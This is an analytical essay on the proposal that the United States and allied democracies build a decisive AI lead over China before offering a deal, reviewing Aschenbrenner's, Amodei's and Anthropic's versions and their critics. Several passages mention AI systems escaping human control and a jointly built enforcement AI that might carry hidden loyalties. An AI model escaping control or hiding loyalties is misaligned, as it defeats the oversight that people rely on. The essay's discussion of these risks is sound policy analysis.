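# Building a Decisive Democratic AI Lead Before Negotiating with China

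## What the strategy proposes and the ideas it rests on

Building a decisive lead before negotiating is a proposed strategy for the competition in artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China. Its supporters want the United States and allied democracies to get so far ahead that China can no longer hope to catch up, and only then to offer China a share in the benefits of advanced AI in return for giving up the race to superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and supporters expect whoever builds it first to hold an enormous military and economic advantage.

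Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out one version in 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published another that October and called it the entente strategy: a coalition of democracies gains an AI advantage and trades its benefits for support. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the company's own version, with a lead of 12 to 24 months as the goal. The details differ, but the order of events is roughly the same:

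1. Gain a lead. The democracies scale up their AI quickly and secure their supply of chips.
2. Keep it. They deny chips and chip-making machines to China, and they stop their own advances from leaking.
3. Offer terms once China's leaders can see that they will not win.
4. Settle into an agreed order, in which China accepts rules on AI and gets its benefits.

The first two steps alone are a policy of staying ahead, which many people in Washington want with no deal in mind. The third step makes the strategy a plan for restraint, meaning a limit that a state accepts on what AI it builds, how fast it builds it, or how it uses it.

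Some people who want a democratic lead in AI oppose waiting for it before negotiating with China. Raimondo (2026), who was US commerce secretary when the first big chip restrictions came in, argues in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* for outcompeting China on the technology while working with it on the risks. Amodei has moved some way in the same direction. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the United States to pursue safety coordination with China while "holding the line" on chips, and he did not mention winning first.

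### What a lead is and where it comes from

A lead is how far one side's best AI systems are ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. If American companies release a model in 2028 and China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030, the lead is one to two years, which is the outcome Anthropic hopes for.

A lead in AI models is only part of a lead in power, and a country whose models are a year ahead could still have no advantage on the battlefield. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, and many of them thought adoption would matter most. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is "wired shut".

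Most of the strategy's practical proposals concern compute, meaning the advanced chips and processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. For over a decade, more compute has made models better fairly predictably. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute to build as the largest models of 2010. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that help them find better methods. Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model a country can run at once, which matters if those copies are doing research or military planning.

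Compute is also the input that a government can most easily withhold, because a handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, whereas ideas and skilled people cross borders. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to these chips and machines the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. This is the reason for export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. But a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still rent time on one in another country, because the American rules cover chip sales but not remote access, as Anthropic points out.

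A lead can also shrink through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A lab asks the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It has a commercial as well as a strategic interest in making the accusation, because it sells the kind of model these labs would copy. If distillation works well, though, it is a problem for the whole strategy, because the follower can get much of what the leader paid to develop within a few months. Chip controls help only partly, since distillation needs some compute but much less than original research.

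### How a small lead might become a decisive one

A decisive lead, also called a decisive strategic advantage, is one large enough that the other side could not resist the leader militarily or economically. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei suggested that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

China, unlike the swordsmen, has nuclear weapons, so a decisive lead probably has to include some way around the nuclear deterrent. Pruet and colleagues give an example of how that could happen. Missile submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 there would be detection methods that planners had not expected until much later. The newest American submarines, built to serve for decades, would face those methods from the start. Other countries'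 submarines would be equally exposed if the United States had the sensors first.

Current leads are much shorter than three years, but some people think a lead of months could be enough because AI increasingly helps to build the next AI. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that one generation might be able to build the next on its own in one or two years. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build new AI.

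A made-up example shows how such a loop affects a lead. Country A is six months ahead of country B. A's systems then become good enough to make its research four times faster. B needs six months to reach the same point, and in that time A does work that would have taken two years at the old pace. When B's own speed-up begins, the gap has therefore grown from half a year's work to two years' work. A is still six months ahead in time, since B will have A's present systems in six months, but their systems at any given moment are now much further apart. The lead is decisive only if A can do something in those six months that B cannot later undo.

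Much depends on a loop whose strength nobody knows. The example assumes that B cannot distil or steal A's models, and that A does not run short of chips, power or time for physical experiments. Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, as more compute leads to better methods and better methods lead to a lasting lead. In *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal agrees that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but warns that it "is not a given" and that bottlenecks could slow progress. Pruet and colleagues list as open questions whether a decisive advantage is possible and how important compute is to national power.

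Supporters who worry about safety also want a wide lead because they fear that in a close race neither side will stop to check whether its systems are under control. A wide lead gives the leader a buffer, the time it can lose by slowing down for safety without being overtaken. In Amodei's January 2026 essay, the democracies gain this buffer by keeping chips from their rivals and use it to build more carefully. With a twelve-month lead, a company could test a worrying model for six months and still be ahead.

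Supporters tend to overlook that using months of the lead for safety testing leaves less of it to convince China that it has lost. A leader who takes the buffer seriously may reach the third step with half the lead that was supposed to make the offer persuasive.

### How the plan could misfire

Four ideas from the study of war and arms control come up again and again in arguments about this strategy.

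A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes to be safe make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind, even if neither wants a confrontation. For example, Washington might cut off chip sales only to avoid facing a stronger Chinese AI, but Beijing might see this as an attempt to hold China down for good and double its spending on AI.

A state has a *commitment problem* when it expects to grow stronger and cannot make a believable promise not to use that strength later. The United States could promise today to leave China's government alone, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had superintelligence. This problem is central to the third step because the offer to China is largely a promise about how the winner will behave after winning.

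*Breakout* means secretly or suddenly abandoning an agreed limit to get ahead. A government might agree to cap the size of AI training runs and then carry out a larger run in a hidden data centre. If a few months' head start can become decisive, the temptation to break out is strong, and so is the fear that the other side already has.

*Preventive action* is sabotage or attack by a state that expects to be weaker if it waits. A government that believed its rival's next model would leave it helpless might wreck the data centre before training finished. The dangerous period is between the first and third steps, when the lead is obvious but does not yet protect the leader.

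### Four levels of restraint

"Cooperation with China" can mean anything from a phone line to a halt in AI development, and people who disagree about whether it is possible often mean different things by it. A lead might obtain four kinds of cooperation, ranked here by how much China would give up in the race.

The least demanding form of negotiation is *talks*, in which officials explain what worries them and neither side gives up anything. Ahead of a US–China session in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. It also warned against expecting a treaty.

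*Joint risk measures* come next. These are practical arrangements that make an accident or a misunderstanding less likely. The standard example is a hotline for reporting incidents, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September 2026 to set one up with China. A hotline can prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

*Limits on use* go further, because a state gives up something it could otherwise do with its AI. The United States and China have agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes extending the principle to biological threats that AI makes worse. In November 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the US treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record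 of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

*Limits on capability* restrict how powerful a system a state may build, or how quickly. They are the only level that slows the race itself, and the hardest to get. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (September 2026), Gewirtz and Sheehan judged that neither country was ready to slow down, but that the two had plenty to discuss.

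The levels are ranked by how much they require a country to give up, and a lower level is not always less valuable. For example, a firm rule that no AI may launch a nuclear weapon could do more good than a loose cap on training. The levels matter for judging the strategy because its central promise is that China will give up competing, which means accepting a limit on capability. Rivals might both want a hotline even when they are evenly matched, so a hotline agreement reached while one of them is ahead is weak evidence that the lead produced it.

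### Two opposed predictions

Supporters of the strategy predict that a rival which knows it cannot win will take a deal, because it gains nothing by racing. They expect that more racing would cost China money and increase the danger for everyone, while a deal would bring it medicines, growth and some guarantee of being left alone. Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that the holdouts would be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world".

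Critics predict that China will not stop racing if it expects to be at the winner's mercy. On this view, China is racing as much to avoid being helpless as to come first, and a bigger American lead makes stopping more dangerous for it. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) argues that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China is virtually certain to race as well, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds a system that nobody can control. That risk would remain even if China backed down, since an American system could also escape control.

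Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, fit neither camp neatly because they favor bargaining from strength but think permanent superiority is the wrong thing to ask for. They expect China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it in second place permanently. They want the United States to seek a deal that binds both sides, and to pressure China into it by threatening to throttle trade.

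Much of the disagreement is about what China's leaders would believe. To bargain, they would have to accept that they had lost, even though American companies themselves call estimates of the lead uncertain and Chinese labs had kept closing the gap for years. They would also have to trust American promises and see no better option in espionage or sabotage. Both predictions could be right for leads of different sizes. A rival six months behind might race harder, while one five years behind might bargain, and the United States would have to get through the first situation to reach the second.

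## Aschenbrenner's plan: win the race, then offer China a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where AI was heading, in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dismissed him. One chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", is the clearest statement of the idea that democracies should win the AI race first and then negotiate with China. Fortune (2025) compared his ambition to that of George Kennan, the American diplomat whose "Long Telegram" of 1946 alerted Washington to the Soviet threat.

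Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the thesis, since he was raising an investment fund around it when the essay came out, as Kannegieter (2024) pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security*. Most of Kannegieter's critique was about things AI supposedly could not do, and that part has held up poorly. The critique also warned that leaders who think they are in a short, existential race can rationalize almost anything to win it, and this concern has held up better.

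### Why the lead has to come before the treaty

The argument starts with military power. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence is different because it would do the research behind every weapon at once. Billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring "complete dominance", and that even a few months might be enough if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop in which AI systems design ever better successors.

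Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope that both countries will agree not to race, because either could break the agreement and quickly pull ahead, a risk known as breakout. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared this to nuclear disarmament. Going from 60,000 warheads to 10,000 was safe, he said, because a side that secretly built another 10,000 would still face destruction. An agreement to have zero warheads would be fragile, because the first country to build one bomb would overturn it. He thinks AI on the verge of superintelligence is like the zero case, because a three-month head start could be decisive. He cites the 1920s and 1930s as a warning, including the Washington Naval Treaty and how quickly Germany built an air force while its neighbors had few planes.

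This is a good argument about incentives, but it mostly leaves out detection. Patel pointed out that big data centers can't be moved, that satellites can see them and that their power use reveals them. A cruise missile could destroy one. If a country is caught cheating in the second week, it will find it much harder to gain a three-month head start. Aschenbrenner didn't dispute this, but moved on to a different danger, that such exposed buildings invite attack. He could have replied that a breakout needs no new building, since a country could run secretly improved methods on computers that inspectors already know about.

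A lead also removes only the leader's fear of breakout. If the United States were two years ahead, it could tolerate three months of secret Chinese work, but China would still have good reason to fear the same from the United States. The treaty Aschenbrenner wants at the end of the race would be as easy to break as the one he rejects at the start, though only the United States could gain from breaking it.

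He also wants a lead because it would give developers time to deal with safety problems. He expects a point in the intelligence explosion when developers are unsure whether they still control their systems. They might then need to wait six months, or move much of their compute to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be ahead. One with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so he expects it would not pause. Even a narrow victory might be ruinous, because both sides would field new weapons that kept upsetting deterrence.

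In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead. He argued that China could make adequate chips and had, in a decade, built new electricity capacity roughly equal to total US capacity. China could also steal American labs' methods, which might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. His plan therefore begins with locking down the labs. He told Patel that the United States would have its two-year lead if it locked them down, but that it probably wouldn't.

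### What China would get

The United States would make the offer "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". China would accept a nonproliferation regime and safety norms in return for a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate because it would know it could not win. The United States would negotiate to avoid a feverish standoff or a last-ditch attempt to sabotage its program.

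The chapter spends only a paragraph on this. There is more in the next one, *IV. The Project*, where he describes two arrangements:

- An inner alliance would build superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it on each other, or on anyone else without mutual consent. He wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries in it.
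- A wider group, open to non-democracies, would share the civilian benefits and get a promise that nobody would use superintelligence offensively against them. Its members would give up superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses that could also be military. The models here are Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

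Aschenbrenner gave Patel a looser version of the offer to China. The United States would respect China, let it do what it wants and leave it a "slice of the galaxy". China could have compute up to some agreed ratio, with "opposing AIs or whatever" to enforce it.

The two versions of the deal differ somewhat. China would depend on American goodwill if it had no superintelligence project, but it would have something to bargain with if it held, say, a third of the world's compute. Aschenbrenner never names the ratio, though it matters a lot. Both versions require a limit on capability, which is the most demanding kind of restraint, and both could leave China in second place for good, which is the term Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

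### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, early stealth and better tank sights. He likes the example because this technology was decisive without being godlike. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same mismatch.

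The hard part is turning two years of AI into 30 years of progress in weapons, and the Gulf War is no evidence that anyone can do that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' objection that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner answers that robotic factories would produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. When he spoke to Patel, he was confident of victory only for a country that had superintelligence, two years and the robots. He thought a country could win sooner, perhaps by hacking or by manipulating enemy generals, and compared this to the few hundred Spaniards who toppled the Aztec Empire.

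Even a huge technical advantage may fail to settle a war. The United States had one in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and left both without getting what it wanted. The Gulf War is itself an awkward precedent, because the coalition's aim was only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein then ruled for another twelve years and spent many of them obstructing weapons inspectors. A nonproliferation regime would need China to comply for decades, so those twelve years are relevant as well as the 100-hour ground war.

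The usual reply is that these were limited wars, which America had the means to win but not the will. Patel brought up Vietnam and Afghanistan to argue that a government without superintelligence would find it hard to crush armed citizens, and Aschenbrenner answered that it could "just nuke the whole country". That is brutal, but America did hold back most of its power. The plan also does not require occupying China. The United States would have to be able to stop Chinese training runs and survive the response, which is closer to the 1991 Gulf War than to Afghanistan. The objection still has some force, because if no president would carry out the threat behind the deal, China's leaders may well guess as much.

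### Could a lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which one state can subdue others in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", which also upends the nuclear balance.

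Aschenbrenner predicts the monopoly in *Situational Awareness*. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces, and factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks the leading country could then destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own.

Several specialists disagree. In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to beat some countermeasures.

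*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026) presents a more detailed case from two guests, a Carnegie Endowment fellow and a former White House technology official. They explained that an attacker has to find all of the defender's nuclear weapons at the same moment. Seawater blocks radar, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal. The defender can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, and keep its real ones in guarded waters near home, as China generally does. Lalwani also asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

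Both guests conceded something to the other side. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, so a deterrent can become vulnerable for a time. Lalwani said that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the calculation, which is the case Aschenbrenner has in mind. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post that sides with him, argues that a deterrent only gives a country time to build a tougher one, and that a country without comparable AI will build it too slowly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large lead could undo the mutual vulnerability that has kept the peace between nuclear powers.

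Countermeasures would therefore work much better against a lead that grows slowly than against a sudden one. The need for certainty is a harder obstacle to overcome, however fast the lead grows. A president would have to risk American cities on an AI system's prediction that a surprise attack nobody could rehearse would succeed. By Aschenbrenner's own account, developers at that time may need six months to find out whether they can trust their systems at all.

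Without the nuclear claim, his plan is much less persuasive. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over the things Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. If China kept its deterrent, it could respond the same way to a demand to give up superintelligence, though it might still take the deal.

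### Would China believe the promise?

If the nuclear claim is right, the promise of noninterference is the weak point of the deal. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. The promise is meant to calm this fear, but it runs into the commitment problem. Aschenbrenner's chapter would not reassure a Chinese official, because he describes the Party as a murderous regime and wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world".

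Patel started to ask whether anyone would get a credible promise out of this. Aschenbrenner replied only that there would be AIs to help enforce things, and the conversation moved on. The idea has some merit. Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI might make binding commitments possible. For example, the two countries might jointly build a system that could shut down part of either side's compute if that side broke the terms. But China would have to check the system for hidden loyalties using AI two years behind America's.

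Allies could be another safeguard. A pact like the Quebec Agreement would bar the United States from using superintelligence against countries outside the pact without its partners' consent, and Aschenbrenner also counts on Congress and the courts. These checks would be worth something to China, although every foreign government with a veto would be an American ally. Aschenbrenner argues that Washington would also fear a breakneck finish to the race, which explains why it would make the promise but not why it would still keep it ten years later.

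The best defense is probably that China needn't believe the promise to accept the deal, since a doubtful guarantee is better than certain defeat. But a government that thinks the guarantee is worthless will compare the deal with what it could still try before the lead becomes absolute, and Aschenbrenner concedes that there is quite a lot. He writes that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous", because there would be only a short time to disable a rival's computers before it pulled away for good. In the interview he described how that moment would look to China, with the Americans having superintelligence in a data center but no robot armies or missile shield yet, so that one successful strike on the building could stop them. His remedy, which he called a terrible option, was to threaten nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did over West Berlin.

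Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over what looks like harmless computing. They think war would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer at about that point, when China would have reason to sign but would also see that it was running out of time to act.

Aschenbrenner's defenders could repair the plan by making the offer earlier, while China can still punish a broken promise, and by letting China keep its deterrent and a real share of compute. China would then find the guarantee easier to believe, but it would also be less sure that it had lost, and the result would look a lot like the arms control between near-equals that Aschenbrenner dismissed.

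### His political forecasts by late 2026

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that the government will take charge of superintelligence whether people like it or not, and says this main claim is descriptive. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The fullest check on these forecasts is the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which has evidence up to May and an update in August. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* adds some later events.

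| Forecast in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 | No such project, but the deadline has not passed |
| The leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily | The labs are still separate and competing |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | It has not |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | No coalition; Washington mostly makes separate deals with individual countries |
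| Key breakthroughs leak to China within 12 to 24 months | Chinese labs caught up a long way, by a different route |

Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions partly came true. In late 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable people at most intellectual work. A year later the Trump administration used the same language for its Genesis Mission, which put national laboratories to work on AI for science. Anthropic signed a $200 million defense contract. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, against the company, and a June order addressed government access to models before release. The government has become more involved with the labs through contracts and pressure, but they remain private companies.

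The coalition has fared worse. The closest thing to it is Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains, which falls far short of allies building superintelligence together and holding a veto over its use. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also records that the United States loosened its chip controls, though Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten them.

The forecast about leaks failed. According to the same post, Chinese labs got close to the frontier on small budgets, mainly through published papers and reverse engineering rather than by stealing models. Distillation complicates that account, since American companies regard it as a kind of theft. But guards and vetted staff at American labs do little to stop a competitor from learning from published research or from the product itself.

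His technical forecasts were much more accurate, including one that electricity would become the main constraint on building data centers. This is a problem for the plan because the technology has advanced about as fast as he expected, but the institutions that were supposed to secure the lead are missing. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that if the government stepped in only at the end, it would be too late to protect the secrets.

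## Amodei and Anthropic: from a coalition of democracies to a two-year lead

Aschenbrenner's plan would leave China's government alone if it gave up superintelligence. Four months later, in October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a similar bargain, but he also wanted the winning coalition to spread democracy. Over the next two years, he and his company, Anthropic, came to say more about how to get a lead and less about what to offer China afterwards.

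### The entente strategy

Most of Amodei's 2024 essay is about what could go right with AI, such as the defeat of most diseases within five to ten years. He was less hopeful about politics. AI could help dictators with propaganda and surveillance, so he saw no reason to expect it to favor democracy on its own. He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrived, meaning systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies.

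His answer was the entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming RAND Corporation paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines. The coalition would use the resulting advantage, which might be only temporary, to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries, much as the United States once shared civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace. In return, those countries would support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.

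The coalition would deal with China last. As more countries join, the holdouts become more isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition than facing a superior enemy alone. If India, Brazil and Indonesia had all joined and were getting new medicines and cheap AI services from the coalition, China would have fewer customers and friends, even if nobody had threatened it. This isolation could put pressure on China with a smaller military lead than Aschenbrenner's plan needs. But it would take years, and it would fail if China could offer benefits of its own, because a country that can get nearly as good AI from Beijing for less money has little reason to support a campaign for democracy.

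Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Democracies would turn their temporary lead into a lasting one and use their better AI to win an "information war" against autocracies. He imagined that everyone would carry an AI version of Srđa Popović, a Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević, and that no dictator could block or censor it. He expected a long struggle that democracies might not win.

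The essay gives the terms for adversaries in half a sentence. They would stop competing, and in return they would get all the benefits and avoid a fight they would lose. Amodei did not explain how anyone would check that China had stopped competing, or whether the information war would end once it had. He admitted that the plan required "extraordinarily wise decisions" about balancing carrot and stick.

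### From a bargain to a buffer

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei was much more pessimistic about getting China to stop. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. He could not see how anyone would convince them to stop.

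This is a strong argument against stopping unilaterally. It is weaker against an agreement with inspections, because the essay assumes enforcement is impossible and doesn't examine how it might work. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, in which adversaries eventually give up. Perhaps Amodei thinks superior force could persuade China where arguments could not, but the January plan does not depend on persuading China.

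The plan is to slow China down without its consent by withholding chips, and to use the resulting buffer for safety while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". A common legal framework would keep companies within the democracies from racing each other too recklessly. Amodei says this would lead to only a "slight moderation" in AI development.

In a footnote, Amodei also says that denying China chips can maintain the buffer for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own. He thinks those are probably the years that matter. If powerful AI took ten years to arrive, the United States would have used up most of its leverage before the dangerous period began.

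Amodei also explains why a balance of power would not satisfy him. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and police sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit. A government could put down protests with drones, have AI read everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty, and give each citizen a persuasive AI companion that promotes the official line. Even if China could not conquer another country, its rulers could use these tools to make themselves almost impossible to remove. Amodei compares this to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several tyrannies hold one another in check while each oppresses its own people.

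This sets him apart from most people who work on arms control, who would generally count it as a success if two nuclear powers agreed on limits and left each other's governments alone. Such an agreement would still leave in place one of the outcomes Amodei fears most.

### Limits on the democracies

Amodei also considers democracies a threat. He ranks those that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies, including his own. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their citizens. Many of these work because doing so would require many people to cooperate, but AI tools need very few people to operate them. He adds that some of the safeguards are already eroding.

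His rule is that democracies should use AI for defense in every way that does not make them more like their autocratic enemies. In practice, he would treat some uses much more strictly than others:

- He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people. Existing American law may not be enough. The government could probably record every public conversation legally, and AI could then work out who was disloyal. He would support new legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.
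- He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, with strict oversight, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear is that a handful of people could control an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, adds that such weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officials.

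In the January essay, Amodei wants democracies to bind themselves to these rules first, then use the precedent to build a worldwide taboo. He also suggests treating the worst uses of AI as crimes against humanity. Proposals in which the leading side accepts restraint first are rare in this debate, and that makes this one more credible. But China's government would have to give up far more than Washington, because it already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

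The limits matter for the lead itself, since the strategy would give one government and its allies more power than any state has had. If the limits are not in place before then, it is hard to see who would impose them. China also has a stake in the limits, because it would have more reason to trust a promise from a president whom courts and legislators can restrain than from one with a private drone army.

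### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published *2028* on May 14, 2026. The paper describes two possible futures, which differ mainly in what Washington does about China's access to American chips and models.

In the good scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, curbs distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The American lead deters aggression and attracts partners, who strengthen it further, and the United States gains "significant leverage" over China on AI governance, trade and strategic competition.

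In the bad scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them faster in its economy and army. Its companies sell cheap AI that is good enough for much of the world, especially poorer countries. This rival offer would undermine the 2024 strategy of sharing AI's benefits with countries that support the democratic coalition.

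Much of the argument's force comes from the choice of scenarios. The scenarios leave out a future in which the United States gets its lead and China responds with sabotage or a crash program, and one in which two closely matched countries agree on limits because both are frightened. Almost anyone would choose a safe American lead if the only alternative were a dangerous tie.

Anthropic gives two reasons why a lead would be good for safety. The more convincing one is the familiar argument for a buffer, and the paper adds that governments in a close race would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. But this reason is about caution in the United States and would hold even if China never agreed to anything.

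The other reason is that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, because a lead gives it more influence over AI safety elsewhere. The paper does not give an example of a lead that produced such cooperation. It does show that Chinese labs could do more, since only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A country that is behind might well want the leader's safety research, which the leader could trade for commitments. But it might also suspect that a proposal to slow down was meant to keep it behind, and the leader would have less reason to accept limits of its own.

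The paper also says that calling the competition a "race" is misleading, because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. This is reasonable, but it removes the moment at which Aschenbrenner would make his offer. Anthropic says a lead is a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, but never says what those terms are or how long the United States should wait before proposing them.

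All three of the paper's recommendations would help Anthropic's business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action on distillation protects its product, and promoting American AI abroad enlarges its market. Quartz described the January essay as a warning delivered from "a podium built out of venture capital". In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

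This is a reason to treat Anthropic as one interested party among several, not to dismiss what it says. Amodei has also asked for mandatory testing that could keep Anthropic's own models off the market, although a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one. Firms that sell chips have the opposite interest and tend to argue the opposite. Outsiders can check many of Anthropic's claims about chips, but they have much less evidence for judging its claim about talks, which is a prediction about how Chinese officials would behave.

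### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| | October 2024 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | A clear advantage, perhaps temporary | A few years gained by withholding chips | 12 to 24 months by 2028, and growing |
| Main use of the lead | Military superiority and a widening coalition | More careful development; containing autocracies | Setting the rules for AI; leverage over Beijing |
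| Democracy abroad | Countries support its spread in return for benefits | Autocracy may no longer be acceptable anywhere | Democratic rules for AI, which should make repression harder |
| Offer to China | All the benefits, if it stops competing | None in the plan for slowing AI | "Favorable terms", not described |

The aim of promoting democracy abroad is much less prominent in the May 2026 paper, which discusses who will write the rules for AI and expresses hope for peaceful relations with China. Some of this change may reflect the difference between a personal essay and a company's policy paper. The offer to China, already vague, became vaguer, while the target for the lead became precise enough to measure.

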